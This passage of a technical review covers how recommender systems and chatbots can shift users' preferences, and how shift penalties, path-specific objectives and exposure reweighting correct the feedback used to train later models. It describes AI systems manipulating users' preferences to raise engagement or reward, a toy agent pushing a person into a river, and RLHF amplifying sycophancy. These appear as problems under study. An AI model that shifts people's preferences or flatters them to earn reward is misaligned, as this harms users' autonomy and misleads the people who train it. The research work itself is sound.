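Adomavicius and colleagues tried to correct ratings they knew were biased. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls the results "very problematic", most likely because the effect of anchoring varies so much between users and between items. It recommends preventing the bias when collecting ratings.

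Later attempts have had some success, but on different problems. The 2022 review describes an algorithm that assumes people move toward earlier ratings that seem plausible and away from ones that don't. It improved predictions of later ratings, but this is weak evidence that it recovered people's own opinions, because those later ratings may contain the same bias. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley corrected for a different anchor, the decisions a reviewer has just made about other cases. Their method increased agreement with the correct decisions by 2% on college admissions data.

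Preventing this bias is easier than removing it afterward. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying a predicted rating. Graphical displays biased people less than numbers did, but no design removed the bias completely. According to the 2022 review, lists of recommended items without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on people's ratings. A site can therefore avoid most of this problem by recommending items without showing predicted ratings, although that doesn't correct the ratings it already has.

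### What each method must know about the past system

| Method | Records needed | Further knowledge or assumptions needed | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | One table of ratings | The value of α, and a recommender that worked as the loop assumes | Amplified patterns, whether or not the recommender amplified them |
| CAFL | Ratings and recommendations from each round, with the estimates behind them | The probability of each recommendation, and no outside cause of both recommendations and ratings | Bias in which items people rated |
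| Anchor removal | Each rating and the prediction displayed with it | How strongly the prediction influenced that user's rating of that item | Bias in the reported number |

Deconvolution needs the fewest records because it uses an assumption in place of the system's history. CAFL needs that history, so it is practical only for a company that saved each version of its recommender or logged the probability of every recommendation. Anchor removal requires knowing how much displayed predictions influence users' ratings, which ordinary logs don't show. To measure this, a company would have to vary the displayed predictions at random, as the laboratory experiments did.

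If a company had always given a small random group of users random recommendations without predicted ratings, it could choose the α that made the corrected patterns in everyone else's ratings match those in the group's. It could also check whether CAFL's estimates agreed with the group's ratings, which predictions would not have anchored. But the company would have had to set up the group before the recommender began to influence its users.

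## Penalizing induced shifts during training

To keep the next system from changing its users' preferences, developers have to change its training objective. They can reduce its reward when it shifts those preferences, or calculate the reward so that shifting them doesn't increase it.

### The distance and the objective

Carroll and colleagues (2022) penalize a recommender for shifting users' preferences. They pick some "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, such as the changes users would go through with a random recommender, and penalize departures from those instead of trying to define bad shifts. But this also penalizes harmless changes that nobody thought to list as safe.

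Let x_t be the item a user picks at step t, u_t the user's actual preferences under the new recommender, and b_t the preferences that user would have had under the baseline. The distance between the two developments is

D(u, b) = Σ_t E[ x_t·u_t − x_t·b_t ]

This is the value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences, minus the value of the same items under the baseline preferences.

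In the paper's circular simulation, the value of an item is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preferences. Suppose a user's preferences would have stayed at 130°, but the recommender moves them to 270° and the user picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 under the new preferences and cos 140° = −0.77 under the old ones, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance. If the user instead picks an item at 200°, halfway between, it is worth 0.34 under both, and the step adds nothing, although the preferences have moved just as far. The distance can therefore be zero even when preferences have shifted. It can also be negative, when the chosen items suit the baseline preferences better than the actual ones.

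Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's initial preferences u_0 and the preferences n_t that the user would have had with random recommendations. Subtracting both distances from engagement, with weights v₁ and v₂, gives the objective

Σ_t E[ x_t·u_t ] − v₁ D(u, u_0) − v₂ D(u, n)

Each distance contains the engagement term x_t·u_t, so the objective simplifies to

Σ_t E[ (1 − v₁ − v₂) x_t·u_t + v₁ x_t·u_0 + v₂ x_t·n_t ]

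The penalty thus amounts to a weighted average of three scores for the same choices. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally (v₁ = v₂ = 1/3). The user's current preferences no longer count if v₁ and v₂ add up to 1, and if the sum is greater than 1, the system loses reward when users enjoy what they pick. The paper's pseudocode adds the distance to the reward, which would encourage shifts, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

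### Results on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the objective on their simulated users, who start near 130° and tend to drift toward 80° under random recommendations. They trained recommenders that planned ahead (long horizon) and recommenders that considered only the next choice (short horizon), with and without the penalty. In the main test, which they call oracle training, the recommenders learned by interacting with the simulated users themselves, and the researchers calculated the scores using the true drift rule. Errors in a learned user model therefore couldn't affect the results, which are averages over 1,000 histories:

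| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Short horizon, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by gathering users in one region of the circle, where they picked items of no value under their initial preferences. The penalty raised the recommender's summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would consider this 30% loss slight, though Carroll and colleagues call it a slight expense. The penalized recommender's engagement is only about 8% below that of the unpenalized short-horizon recommender, which may be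 the fairer comparison for a company that doesn't yet optimize for long-term engagement.

The penalty also improved the short-horizon recommender's summed score, from 9.69 to 12.90, and its engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20. This doesn't show that penalties generally increase engagement, because a system that optimizes one step at a time doesn't optimize the total over a whole history. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalized version's behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

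The summed score is weak evidence that the penalty helped users. The penalized recommenders were trained on that sum, while the others were trained on only one of its three parts, so a higher sum mainly shows that the training worked. The paper's introduction also uses the sum to rate the long-horizon recommender 35% worse than the short-horizon one, and the short-horizon one 40% worse than the penalized one. The simulated users' preferences, which stayed closer to both baselines when the long-horizon recommender had the penalty, are better evidence. But the researchers designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and the results don't show how often this happens on real platforms.

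### Removing the incentive

The alternative is to give the system no reason to shift its users. Work on this approach uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from a system's decision, through the things it affects, to its reward. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system has an "instrumental control incentive" when it has a reason to influence something as a means to reward. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to the reward.

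A recommender rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by showing posts that change the user's opinions. The paper suggests rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The recommender would still try to show posts the user likes, but changing the user's opinions wouldn't increase its reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that this works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions.

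*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to systems that act over many steps. In the paper, delicate state is any part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Users' preferences are an example, since it may be unethical to rank people's political views, let alone reward a system for promoting the right ones. The rest, such as how often people visit a site, is robust state, which the system is allowed to try to influence.

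A path-specific objective scores each possible action in two steps:

1. Predict how the delicate state would develop if the system took a default action instead.
2. Calculate the reward the action would earn if the delicate state developed in that way, while everything else responded to the action normally.

The default can come from a trusted policy, such as random recommendations. If developers can't simulate one, they can use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences at their present values.

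Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate state, the agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Barging then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

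In a second version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. Its average reward is 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that makes no mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage in many cases. A recommender with the same flexibility would serve whatever tastes users now have, including any it gave them by accident.

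The second experiment used a simulated site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in any topic they were shown, and those who clicked visited more often. Recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps, copies of the most successful ones replaced the least successful. This selection favored recommenders that made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculated the selection score as if users' preferences had developed without the recommender's influence.

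Over 100 runs, the change slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. All three kinds of default had similar effects, though random recommendations worked slightly better. Loyalty changed as much as before, which was intended because the researchers hadn't marked it as delicate.

But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed people the same topics more often. An earlier method moved recommenders between groups of users so that no recommender could benefit from the changes it caused. This seemed to work better at first because it slowed learning, which kept drift low. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased.

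### Accidental shifts and remaining incentives

Removing the incentive protects users only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since these views already withstand pressure from many directions, but they regard proving stability as an open problem. They add that stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting today also radicalizes them, since a recommender would show that content even without an incentive to radicalize anyone.

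A shift penalty applies whether or not the system gains from the shift. If the radicalized user picks videos that would have repelled them under the baseline, the distance grows and the reward falls. A penalty can therefore discourage accidental shifts that a path-specific objective ignores.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty doesn't remove the incentive to influence users. All three of its scores depend on the item the user actually picks, and the recommender can affect that pick by changing the user's preferences. This leaves a path from the recommendations through preferences to the reward, even if v₁ + v₂ = 1. The recommender can raise its reward by moving users toward preferences that make them choose what they would have valued under the baselines. A path-specific objective blocks this path by using the baseline preferences both to predict the choice and to score it.

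Both methods need a model of how users would have developed under the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues note that, over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't measure the effects that a path-specific objective requires. We can't observe how a real user's visits would respond to one recommender while their preferences developed as they would have under another. Developers must therefore calculate these effects in a simulation or make further assumptions. They must also decide which parts of a user's state are delicate, which is partly a moral question.

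### How a penalty can fail

A penalty for departing from people's initial preferences gives a system a reason to stop those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person starts out caring only about delivering finished soups, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximizes reward under the person's initial preferences would physically block them from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would improve the team's score. Similarly, a recommender might never show someone jazz because they might come to like it.

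Adding the random-recommendation baseline should reduce this problem because it allows for natural change, but the results above suggest that some of the problem may remain. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's choices suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28) or those they would have had with random recommendations (4.57). These scores don't measure how far preferences moved, so a more direct check would be to compare how much users change under the penalized system with how much they change under random recommendations. If they change much less under the penalized system, it is preventing some of their natural change.

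A shift penalty can also discourage teaching. For the users who learned from a chatbot to check sources, a correct answer scores 0.85 higher than a confident wrong one under their current preferences, but the two score the same under both baselines, so averaging the three equally leaves a gap of 0.28. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the exact solution for penalized training with β = 0.5 is a successor that gives the correct answer 64% of the time, compared with 84% without the shift penalty.

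Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender harms people when it stops them from becoming who they want to be, by trapping them in preferences they would rather not have. The 2024 paper points out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a system for education or therapy. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for education, which would allow ordinary teaching but still penalize an AI tutor for teaching much better than a human does.

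Finally, the penalty can be only as accurate as the estimated baseline. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper also scored the recommenders with the learned user model, which is all a real company would have. For the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, the true distance from preferences under random recommendations was 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58. The learned model's estimate was 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53, less than half the true shift. For the penalized recommender, its estimate of 1.54 was much closer in absolute terms to the true value of 0.71. The model's largest error was therefore on the system that most needed a penalty, perhaps because that system's users ended up in situations that were rare in the logs.

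The errors did little damage in this test. The learned model still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. A penalized recommender trained on the learned model had a true summed score of 15.52, slightly below the 16.05 from training on the simulated users themselves (oracle training). But the logs in this test were unusually informative about the random baseline.

A company without such data could do much worse. Suppose users choose bullet points 60% of the time and would have chosen them 53% of the time without the chatbot, but the company estimates the second figure at 58%. The true difference in the score gap is 0.285, but the penalty is based on a difference of 0.083, so about 70% of the induced shift goes unpenalized. If the company's estimate were too low instead, the penalty would also apply to changes that users had made on their own.

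### Choosing the weights

Carroll and colleagues present their weighted sum as a hedge between several plausible definitions of value, and leave the developer to choose the weights. Equal weights are a reasonable hedge, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer them.

The choice matters less than one might expect for the four recommenders in the table. If both distances have the same weight v, recalculating the objective from the table's figures gives the highest score to the unpenalized long-horizon recommender when v is below about 0.12, to the penalized short-horizon one between 0.12 and 0.16, and to the penalized long-horizon one above that. The penalized long-horizon recommender would therefore still score highest at half the weight that Carroll and colleagues gave the baselines, or more. These results hold only for these recommenders and this simulation, and training new recommenders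 at each weight would change the thresholds.

The example of Bob and the conspiracy content shows how a weight can be too low. Suppose Bob's original preferences serve as both baselines and have a combined weight of w = v₁ + v₂. After the first push, each further push scores 100(1 − w) − 100w = 100 − 200w, while always leaving him alone scores 10 per step. If w is below 0.45, pushing scores higher in total over a long enough horizon. At w = 0.4, that means a horizon of 13 steps or more. The equal weighting has w = 2/3, which protects Bob. But Diana, who needs a nudge to exercise, has the same scores, so any weight that protects Bob over every horizon will also keep her AI trainer from ever nudging her. To treat the two cases differently, a developer has to use different weights for different kinds of change, perhaps a low weight on changes that come from learning facts and a high one on growing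 attachment to the product.

Developers can also choose a target and derive the penalty's weight from it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) do this for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They require that training leave the model no more sycophantic than it was at the start. Of the models that meet this requirement, they find the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, and show that a specific penalty on agreement leads to it.

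The size of this penalty is easy to calculate for a single question. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time and ordinary training would raise this to 40%. Bringing it back to 20% requires subtracting β[ln(40/60) − ln(20/80)], or about 0.98β, from the reward of every agreeing answer. The developer doesn't have to decide how much engagement to give up for a given reduction in sycophancy. But the target applies to the model's behavior, so meeting it doesn't ensure that users' preferences stay near any baseline. It also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the starting model already had.

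Kanwal and Tran's influence budget sets a target for users' preferences themselves. They leave the size of the budget and the choice of baseline open, and argue that requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, such as persistent and personalized ones. To meet such a limit, a developer could raise the penalty weight during training until the estimated shift falls below it. For example, a company might allow its chatbot to raise the share of users who choose bullet points at most two percentage points above the no-chatbot baseline. If it estimated that baseline at 58% when it was really 53%, it would allow a share of 60%, which is a real shift of seven points.

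## Reweighting feedback by exposure

In exposure reweighting, a company leaves the feedback as it is and changes how much each person's answers count when it trains the next model. This requires only a record of how much each person has used the system, whereas a shift penalty requires an estimate of what users would have preferred without it. The mathematics comes from research on recommender systems, whose users rate only a few of the available items.

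### Inverse-propensity weighting

People mostly watch and rate films they like, so a film site's data contain too few low ratings. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with the propensity P_ui, the probability that user u rates item i. Suppose the site has U users and I items, and wants the average of some quantity δ_ui over every pair of user and item, such as the squared error of its predicted ratings:

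R = (1/UI) Σ δ_ui

The site can calculate δ_ui only where it has a rating. Let O_ui be 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each known value by its propensity:

R_IPS = (1/UI) Σ O_ui δ_ui / P_ui

The expected value of O_ui is P_ui, so each pair's expected contribution is P_ui δ_ui / P_ui = δ_ui, and the estimate is right on average. This requires every propensity to be above zero, because reweighting can't correct for pairs whose ratings are never observed.

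The same formula works for ratings of a chatbot. Suppose it writes 1,000 coding answers, of which users like 40%, and 1,000 casual replies, of which they like 90%, so the true average is 65%. But users rate 20% of the coding answers and only 5% of the casual replies, so the company receives 200 coding ratings (80 positive) and 50 casual ones (45 positive). The raw average is 125/250 = 50%. Dividing by the propensities gives (80/0.2 + 45/0.05) / 2,000 = 65%.

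In a simulation where they knew every film rating, Schnabel and colleagues compared two flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some films that users would give one star, and the other predicted five stars for some four-star films. The first had a true average error of 0.102 stars, and the second 0.026. When calculated from the observed ratings without weighting, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look better, because users rarely rated films they disliked. Reweighting the ratings by exposure recovered the true errors.

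Reweighting also helped with real ratings. The researchers trained models on songs that Yahoo users had chosen to rate and tested them on randomly chosen songs. The mean squared error was 1.89 without weights and 0.99 with them. In a mock online coat shop with 290 shoppers, the error fell less, from 1.20 to 1.09.

The weights make estimates noisier. A rating with a propensity of 0.001 counts 1,000 times, so a few unusual ratings can dominate the average. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of user-item pairs often reduces this noise but introduces a small bias. Schnabel and colleagues also show that overestimating very small propensities can help.

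When users decide what to rate, the company has to estimate the propensities too, and poor estimates may correct little. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a language model's reasoning passed a faithfulness test. The true rate was 50.7%, but the rate among problems the model had answered correctly was about 58%. Weights based on each problem's number of steps lowered the 58% only to 56.4%, closing 23% of the gap.

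### The doubly robust form

A doubly robust estimate combines propensities with predictions of the missing values, so that either can make up for errors in the other. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation*, give it in this form, where hats mark estimates:

R_DR = (1/UI) Σ [ δ̂_ui + O_ui (δ_ui − δ̂_ui) / P̂_ui ]

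The first term predicts a value for every pair. The second uses the known values to correct those predictions. For each pair, the expected error is

(P_ui − P̂_ui)(δ_ui − δ̂_ui) / P̂_ui

which is zero if either the propensity or the prediction is right.

Suppose the company with 1,000 coding answers and 1,000 casual replies wrongly believes that users rate 10% of the casual replies. Inverse-propensity weighting then gives an average of 42.5% instead of the correct 65%. If the company correctly predicts that users like 40% of the coding answers and 90% of the casual replies, the doubly robust estimate is 65% despite the wrong propensity. If it instead has the right propensities but predicts 60% for both, the estimate is also 65%. If both the propensity and the predictions are wrong, the estimate is 57.5%.

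Zheng and colleagues tested several refinements of this method on simulated film ratings. Improving one property of the estimated propensities, such as how well they matched actual rating frequencies, did not reliably reduce the bias or noise of the result. They propose optimizing for all these properties at once.

### Exposure weights and caps

An exposure weight uses the same idea to change the influence of groups of users. Let e be a user's exposure when they gave a label, q(e) the share of labels that come from people with that exposure, and t(e) the share of influence the company wants them to have. Each label gets the weight

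w(e) = t(e) / q(e)

If heavy users give 60% of the labels but should have 20% of the influence, each of their labels gets a weight of 1/3. To train a reward model on pairwise choices, the company multiplies each choice's loss by its weight and minimizes

−Σ w(e_j) log σ(r(x_j, chosen) − r(x_j, rejected))

A simpler method is to cap each person's total weight. If a person has given n labels and the cap is c, each label gets the weight min(1, c/n), so nobody counts for more than c labels. The cap doesn't directly account for exposure, so someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years but rated only one answer keeps full weight.

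Choosing a cap involves a trade-off familiar to privacy researchers, who also limit each person's contribution. A higher cap requires them to add more random noise to hide individuals. But *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that a strict cap cuts off the most unusual contributors, who may be the most interesting. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), which measures the effects of online advertising, sets its daily cap at a quantile of the number of contributions per person. Capping also requires the company to keep records linking all of a person's contributions, which it might otherwise delete to protect their privacy. Exposure weights need even longer records, covering use as well as feedback.

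*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) formally limits the effect of one person's labels. Changing all of them can raise the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. But the limit weakens when many people's labels change in the same direction. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 for one person and e^(20ε), or about 7.4, for 20 people, even ignoring δ. A model that shifts all its heavy users the same way could therefore still have a large effect on its successor.

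### Heavy users in a worked example

Suppose 100 people give 1,000 labels comparing two styles of answer. Twenty heavy users give 30 labels each, together making up 60% of the total, and 80 light users give five each. Among the heavy users, 70% prefer style A, compared with 40% of the light users, and everyone always chooses the style they prefer.

| Weighting | Heavy users' influence | Estimated share preferring A | Effective labels |
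|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 60% | 58% | 1,000 |
| Cap of 15 labels per person | 43% | 53% | 891 |
| Cap of 10 labels per person | 33% | 50% | 771 |
| One vote per user | 20% | 46% | 600 |
| No heavy users | 0% | 40% | 400 |

Suppose that without exposure to the chatbot, 55% of the heavy users would have preferred A, and the light users' preferences would have been the same. Then 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 40% = 43% of all users would have preferred A. Counting one vote per user gives a figure three points too high, because it still includes the heavy users' changed preferences. Dropping the heavy users gives a figure three points too low, because even without the chatbot they would have liked A more than light users do.

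These differences can have large effects on the successor. Suppose the starting model uses both styles equally and penalized training with β = 0.1 reaches its exact solution. The successor would then use style A 96% of the time under the raw labels, 17% under one vote per user, and 6% under the counterfactual preferences.

The last column of the table shows the cost in precision. The effective number of labels is

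n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

With one vote per user, each of the heavy users' 600 labels has a weight of 1/3 and each of the light users' 400 labels has a weight of 2. The effective sample size is 1,000² / (600/9 + 400 × 4) = 600, so the weighted labels are about as informative as 600 equally weighted ones.

That formula treats the labels as independent, but in this example each person always makes the same choice. Applying the formula to people instead, with each person's total weight as w, gives an effective sample size of 50 people for the raw labels and 100 for one vote per user, so weighting would make the estimate more precise. Real users' choices are somewhere between independent and always the same, so a company should estimate the noise by resampling people rather than labels.

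### What weights cannot restore

Any weighting of the two groups gives an average between 40% and 70%. Giving heavy users 10% of the weight produces the correct 43%, with 7 points from heavy users and 36 from light users. But the company could choose that weight only if it already knew that 55% of the heavy users would have preferred A.

The same weight would also fail on other questions. Suppose 40% of both groups now like answers that end with a follow-up question, but 60% of the heavy users would have liked them if they had never used the chatbot. The target is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%, but any weighting of the two groups gives 40%. Reweighting only changes how much each user's labels count, so it can't recover preferences that are no longer in the labels.

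Giving all the weight to feedback from lightly exposed people works only if it shows what everyone else would have wanted with less exposure. As with any estimate from logs, that requires overlap (lightly exposed people among every kind of user) and a record of everything that affects both exposure and preferences. But unexposed people are now scarce. Liking the chatbot's style can also lead people to use it more, and logs rarely record that preference directly.

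Heavy users also differ from light users for reasons unrelated to influence. They may be programmers who need shorter explanations, people who write for a living, or the users who know the product best. Suppose heavy users choose a correct answer over a confident wrong one 70% of the time, and light users do so 50% of the time. If heavy users are 20% of users but give 60% of the labels, the correct answer gets 62% of the vote when every label counts equally and 54% when every user does. If the company drops the heavy users, it gets 50%, and the reward model learns no preference for the truth.

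Separating labels by type of task would help with some of this. A company could reduce heavy users' influence on style while leaving it unchanged on questions with checkable answers. It could also compare heavy and light users within the same task, so that giving heavy users less weight didn't also give programming less weight.

Even the target share of influence is debatable. If heavy users have 60% of the conversations, they will receive about 60% of the successor's answers. A company that wants to satisfy users in as many conversations as possible might therefore keep heavy users' influence at 60%. With both groups' counterfactual preferences, the target would then be 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 40% = 49%, instead of 43%. Counting people equally protects occasional users, but it makes the successor worse for heavy users.

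A company with old records could give more weight to the labels that today's heavy users gave when they were new users. If 55% of them preferred A then, and their preferences would have stayed the same without the model's influence, combining their early labels with the light users' labels would give the correct 43%. But this uses starting preferences as the baseline, so it also removes natural shifts. The old labels also compare answers from outdated models, and users who gave no feedback in their first weeks have no early labels to reweight.

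Exposure also matters for paid annotators, who may compare answers all day. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the effect of repetitive labeling on people's preferences as an open question. Using professional annotators instead of heavy users may therefore replace one kind of heavy exposure with another.

### Heavy-user bias in A/B tests

The share of heavy users in a dataset depends partly on how long the company collects data. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for tests that randomly give some users a new feature. If a website has 100 heavy users who visit every day and 100 other users who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day, a one-day test reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of whom are heavy users.

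A test that runs for k days has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of reaching someone who visits with probability p each day. After a week, the test has reached 99% of the site's light users, but someone who visits on 1% of days has only a 26% chance of appearing in a month. When a site has many such people, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, so doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

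The proposed correction uses this pattern to estimate what an endless test would show. If h(k) is the result after k days and its bias is b/k, then

k·h(k) − (k − 1)·h(k − 1)

cancels the bias. To reduce noise, the method leaves out each day in turn and averages the results. In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, this reduced the average error from 0.022 to −0.002. When the effect also faded as people used the feature more, the error fell from 0.037 to 0.013. The correction was less successful there because it adjusts for who appears in the test, and people's responses were also changing with exposure.

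It also assumes that the new feature doesn't affect how often people visit. A chatbot that made users more attached could violate this assumption by turning light users into heavy ones. The paper recommends comparing the number of active days between the two groups, which would show whether this had happened during the test.

A company that trains a successor on the first days of feedback after a launch faces the same problem, because heavy users are the first to try the new version. Waiting longer would bring in more light users but would also give everyone more exposure.

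### Who gives feedback to a chatbot

Among people who use a chatbot equally often, some rate its answers much more often than others do, and some kinds of answer attract more ratings. Han and colleagues observed that users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the refusal is right, so a model that predicts hearts can penalize valid refusals. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. Models trained on those ratings favored long answers over clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the task instead of judging the answer.

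If task type were the only problem, a company could correct for it without individual propensities by using post-stratification. It would calculate the share of positive ratings within each type of conversation, then average those shares, weighting each type by its share of all conversations. If it instead grouped the ratings by user group and weighted each group by its share of all users, each user would get one vote on average.

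Post-stratification fails if, within each group, people's willingness to rate an answer depends on whether they liked it. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of a chatbot's travel answers and a thumbs-down to 6%. They could have liked a quarter of the answers and rated 8% of those they liked and 8% of those they didn't. The same data would result if they liked 80% of the answers and rated 2.5% of those they liked and 30% of those they didn't.

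In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) took answers that GPT-4 had already scored, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. The raw average of the simulated ratings missed the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped the answers by topic came within 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough prior information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Versions without that information missed by 22 to 33 points.

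Morandi and Viswanathan suggest getting this information from the thumbs-up rate and the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. The travel example shows why that can mislead, because a high ratio could mean either that unhappy users respond more or that the answers are bad. Asking a random sample of users to rate an answer would give better evidence if most of them replied.

### CausalRM and ImplicitRM

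Two methods from 2026 use propensities to train reward models. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) uses feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes. It corrects for mistaken feedback by modeling how the errors arise, so that the corrected loss matches the loss the model would have had if the feedback had no errors. For example, if 10% of choices were slips and 58% of the recorded choices were for A, A's true share would be (58 − 10)/(100 − 2 × 10) = 60%. It also weights each training example using the probability that a user gives feedback on that answer, because people respond most to answers they feel strongly about.

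CausalRM improved results by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a language model handles harmful requests. But neither correction addresses the influence of earlier models. A user who has come to prefer bullet points chooses them deliberately rather than by mistake, and will keep choosing them no matter how often they give feedback.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, which learns from actions such as copying an answer. If someone doesn't copy an answer, they may have disliked it, or they may have liked it and had no use for a copy. ImplicitRM therefore represents a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

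Y = Y* · T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if they are inclined to act, and Y is 1 if they copy it. From the prompt and the answer, one neural network estimates the probability p that Y* is 1, and another estimates the probability t that T is 1. If the user copied the answer, the probability that they liked it is g = 1. If they didn't, it is

g = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For p = 0.6 and t = 0.3, this gives 51%, so a missing copy says little about an answer that people seldom copy. For t = 0.9 it gives 13%. The preference network then learns by minimizing the average of

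−[ g log p + (1 − g) log(1 − p) ]

with g held fixed during each update. The propensity network has a matching loss, which uses the probability that the user was inclined to act.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets by hiding some of the labels to imitate missing copies. They compared its predictions with the full labels, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average:

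| Dataset | Treating every missing copy as a dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Earlier methods had already achieved most of the improvement over the simple approach. On the safety data, removing either the treatment of missing copies or the estimated propensities lowered ImplicitRM's R² to between 0.65 and 0.68.

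The researchers also trained language models with the reward models and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the safety of the answers. Replacing the simple reward model with ImplicitRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety score from 0.838 to 0.926 on HarmBench, from 0.765 to 0.883 on WildGuardMix, and from 0.901 to 0.971 on StrongReject. Qwen3-4B also improved on all three benchmarks.

These tests used no real copying behavior. The simulated users' inclination to act depended on whether they liked the answer. In the paper's main example, it depends instead on the type of conversation, because people copy factual answers more than casual replies. The proof that the loss is unbiased also assumes that the estimated probabilities are already correct. Only the product pt can be estimated from copies, so an answer with p = 0.6 and t = 0.3 gets copied 18% of the time, as does one with p = 0.3 and t = 0.6. The two losses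 are symmetric, so swapping the estimates would fit the copies equally well. As with the travel ratings, choosing between the two explanations requires information besides the feedback.

ImplicitRM's propensity depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it would be the same for a new user and for someone who had used the chatbot daily for two years. The method therefore can't weight users equally. At best, it would recover how much current users like each answer, with heavy users weighted by how many answers they receive. In the worked example, if heavy users receive 60% of the answers, this estimate equals the raw 58%.

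### Proposals to give heavy users less weight

As of December 2026, no published method appears to give users less weight because exposure to earlier versions of a language model may have changed their preferences. The closest is *InitGen* (2026), which trains an assistant to suggest ways of starting an interaction. It uses an activity weight to reduce the influence of highly active users, who produce more records and stronger click signals. This raised the click rate from 1.06% to 1.12%, mainly because people who had seldom responded before clicked more often. A separate weight favoring more reliable feedback raised the click rate by a further 19.6%.

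The activity weight corrects an imbalance between groups of users, but the experiment doesn't show whether exposure had changed anyone's preferences. Giving less responsive users more influence should produce suggestions they like better even if no heavy user's tastes have changed since their first day.

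## What carries over to language models

Each correction relies on some features of recommender systems that chatbots lack or only partly share:

| Recommender system | Language model | Consequence for the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed catalogue of items | Newly written text | Few answers ever recur, so companies must compare features of answers |
| A log of every slate and choice | One answer, or sometimes two | Most reactions have no recorded alternative |
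| Random recommendations as a baseline | No obvious equivalent | The baseline has to come from somewhere else |
| Many past recommenders | A few versions that nearly everyone gets | Exposure varies mainly with the date and with how much people choose to use the chatbot |
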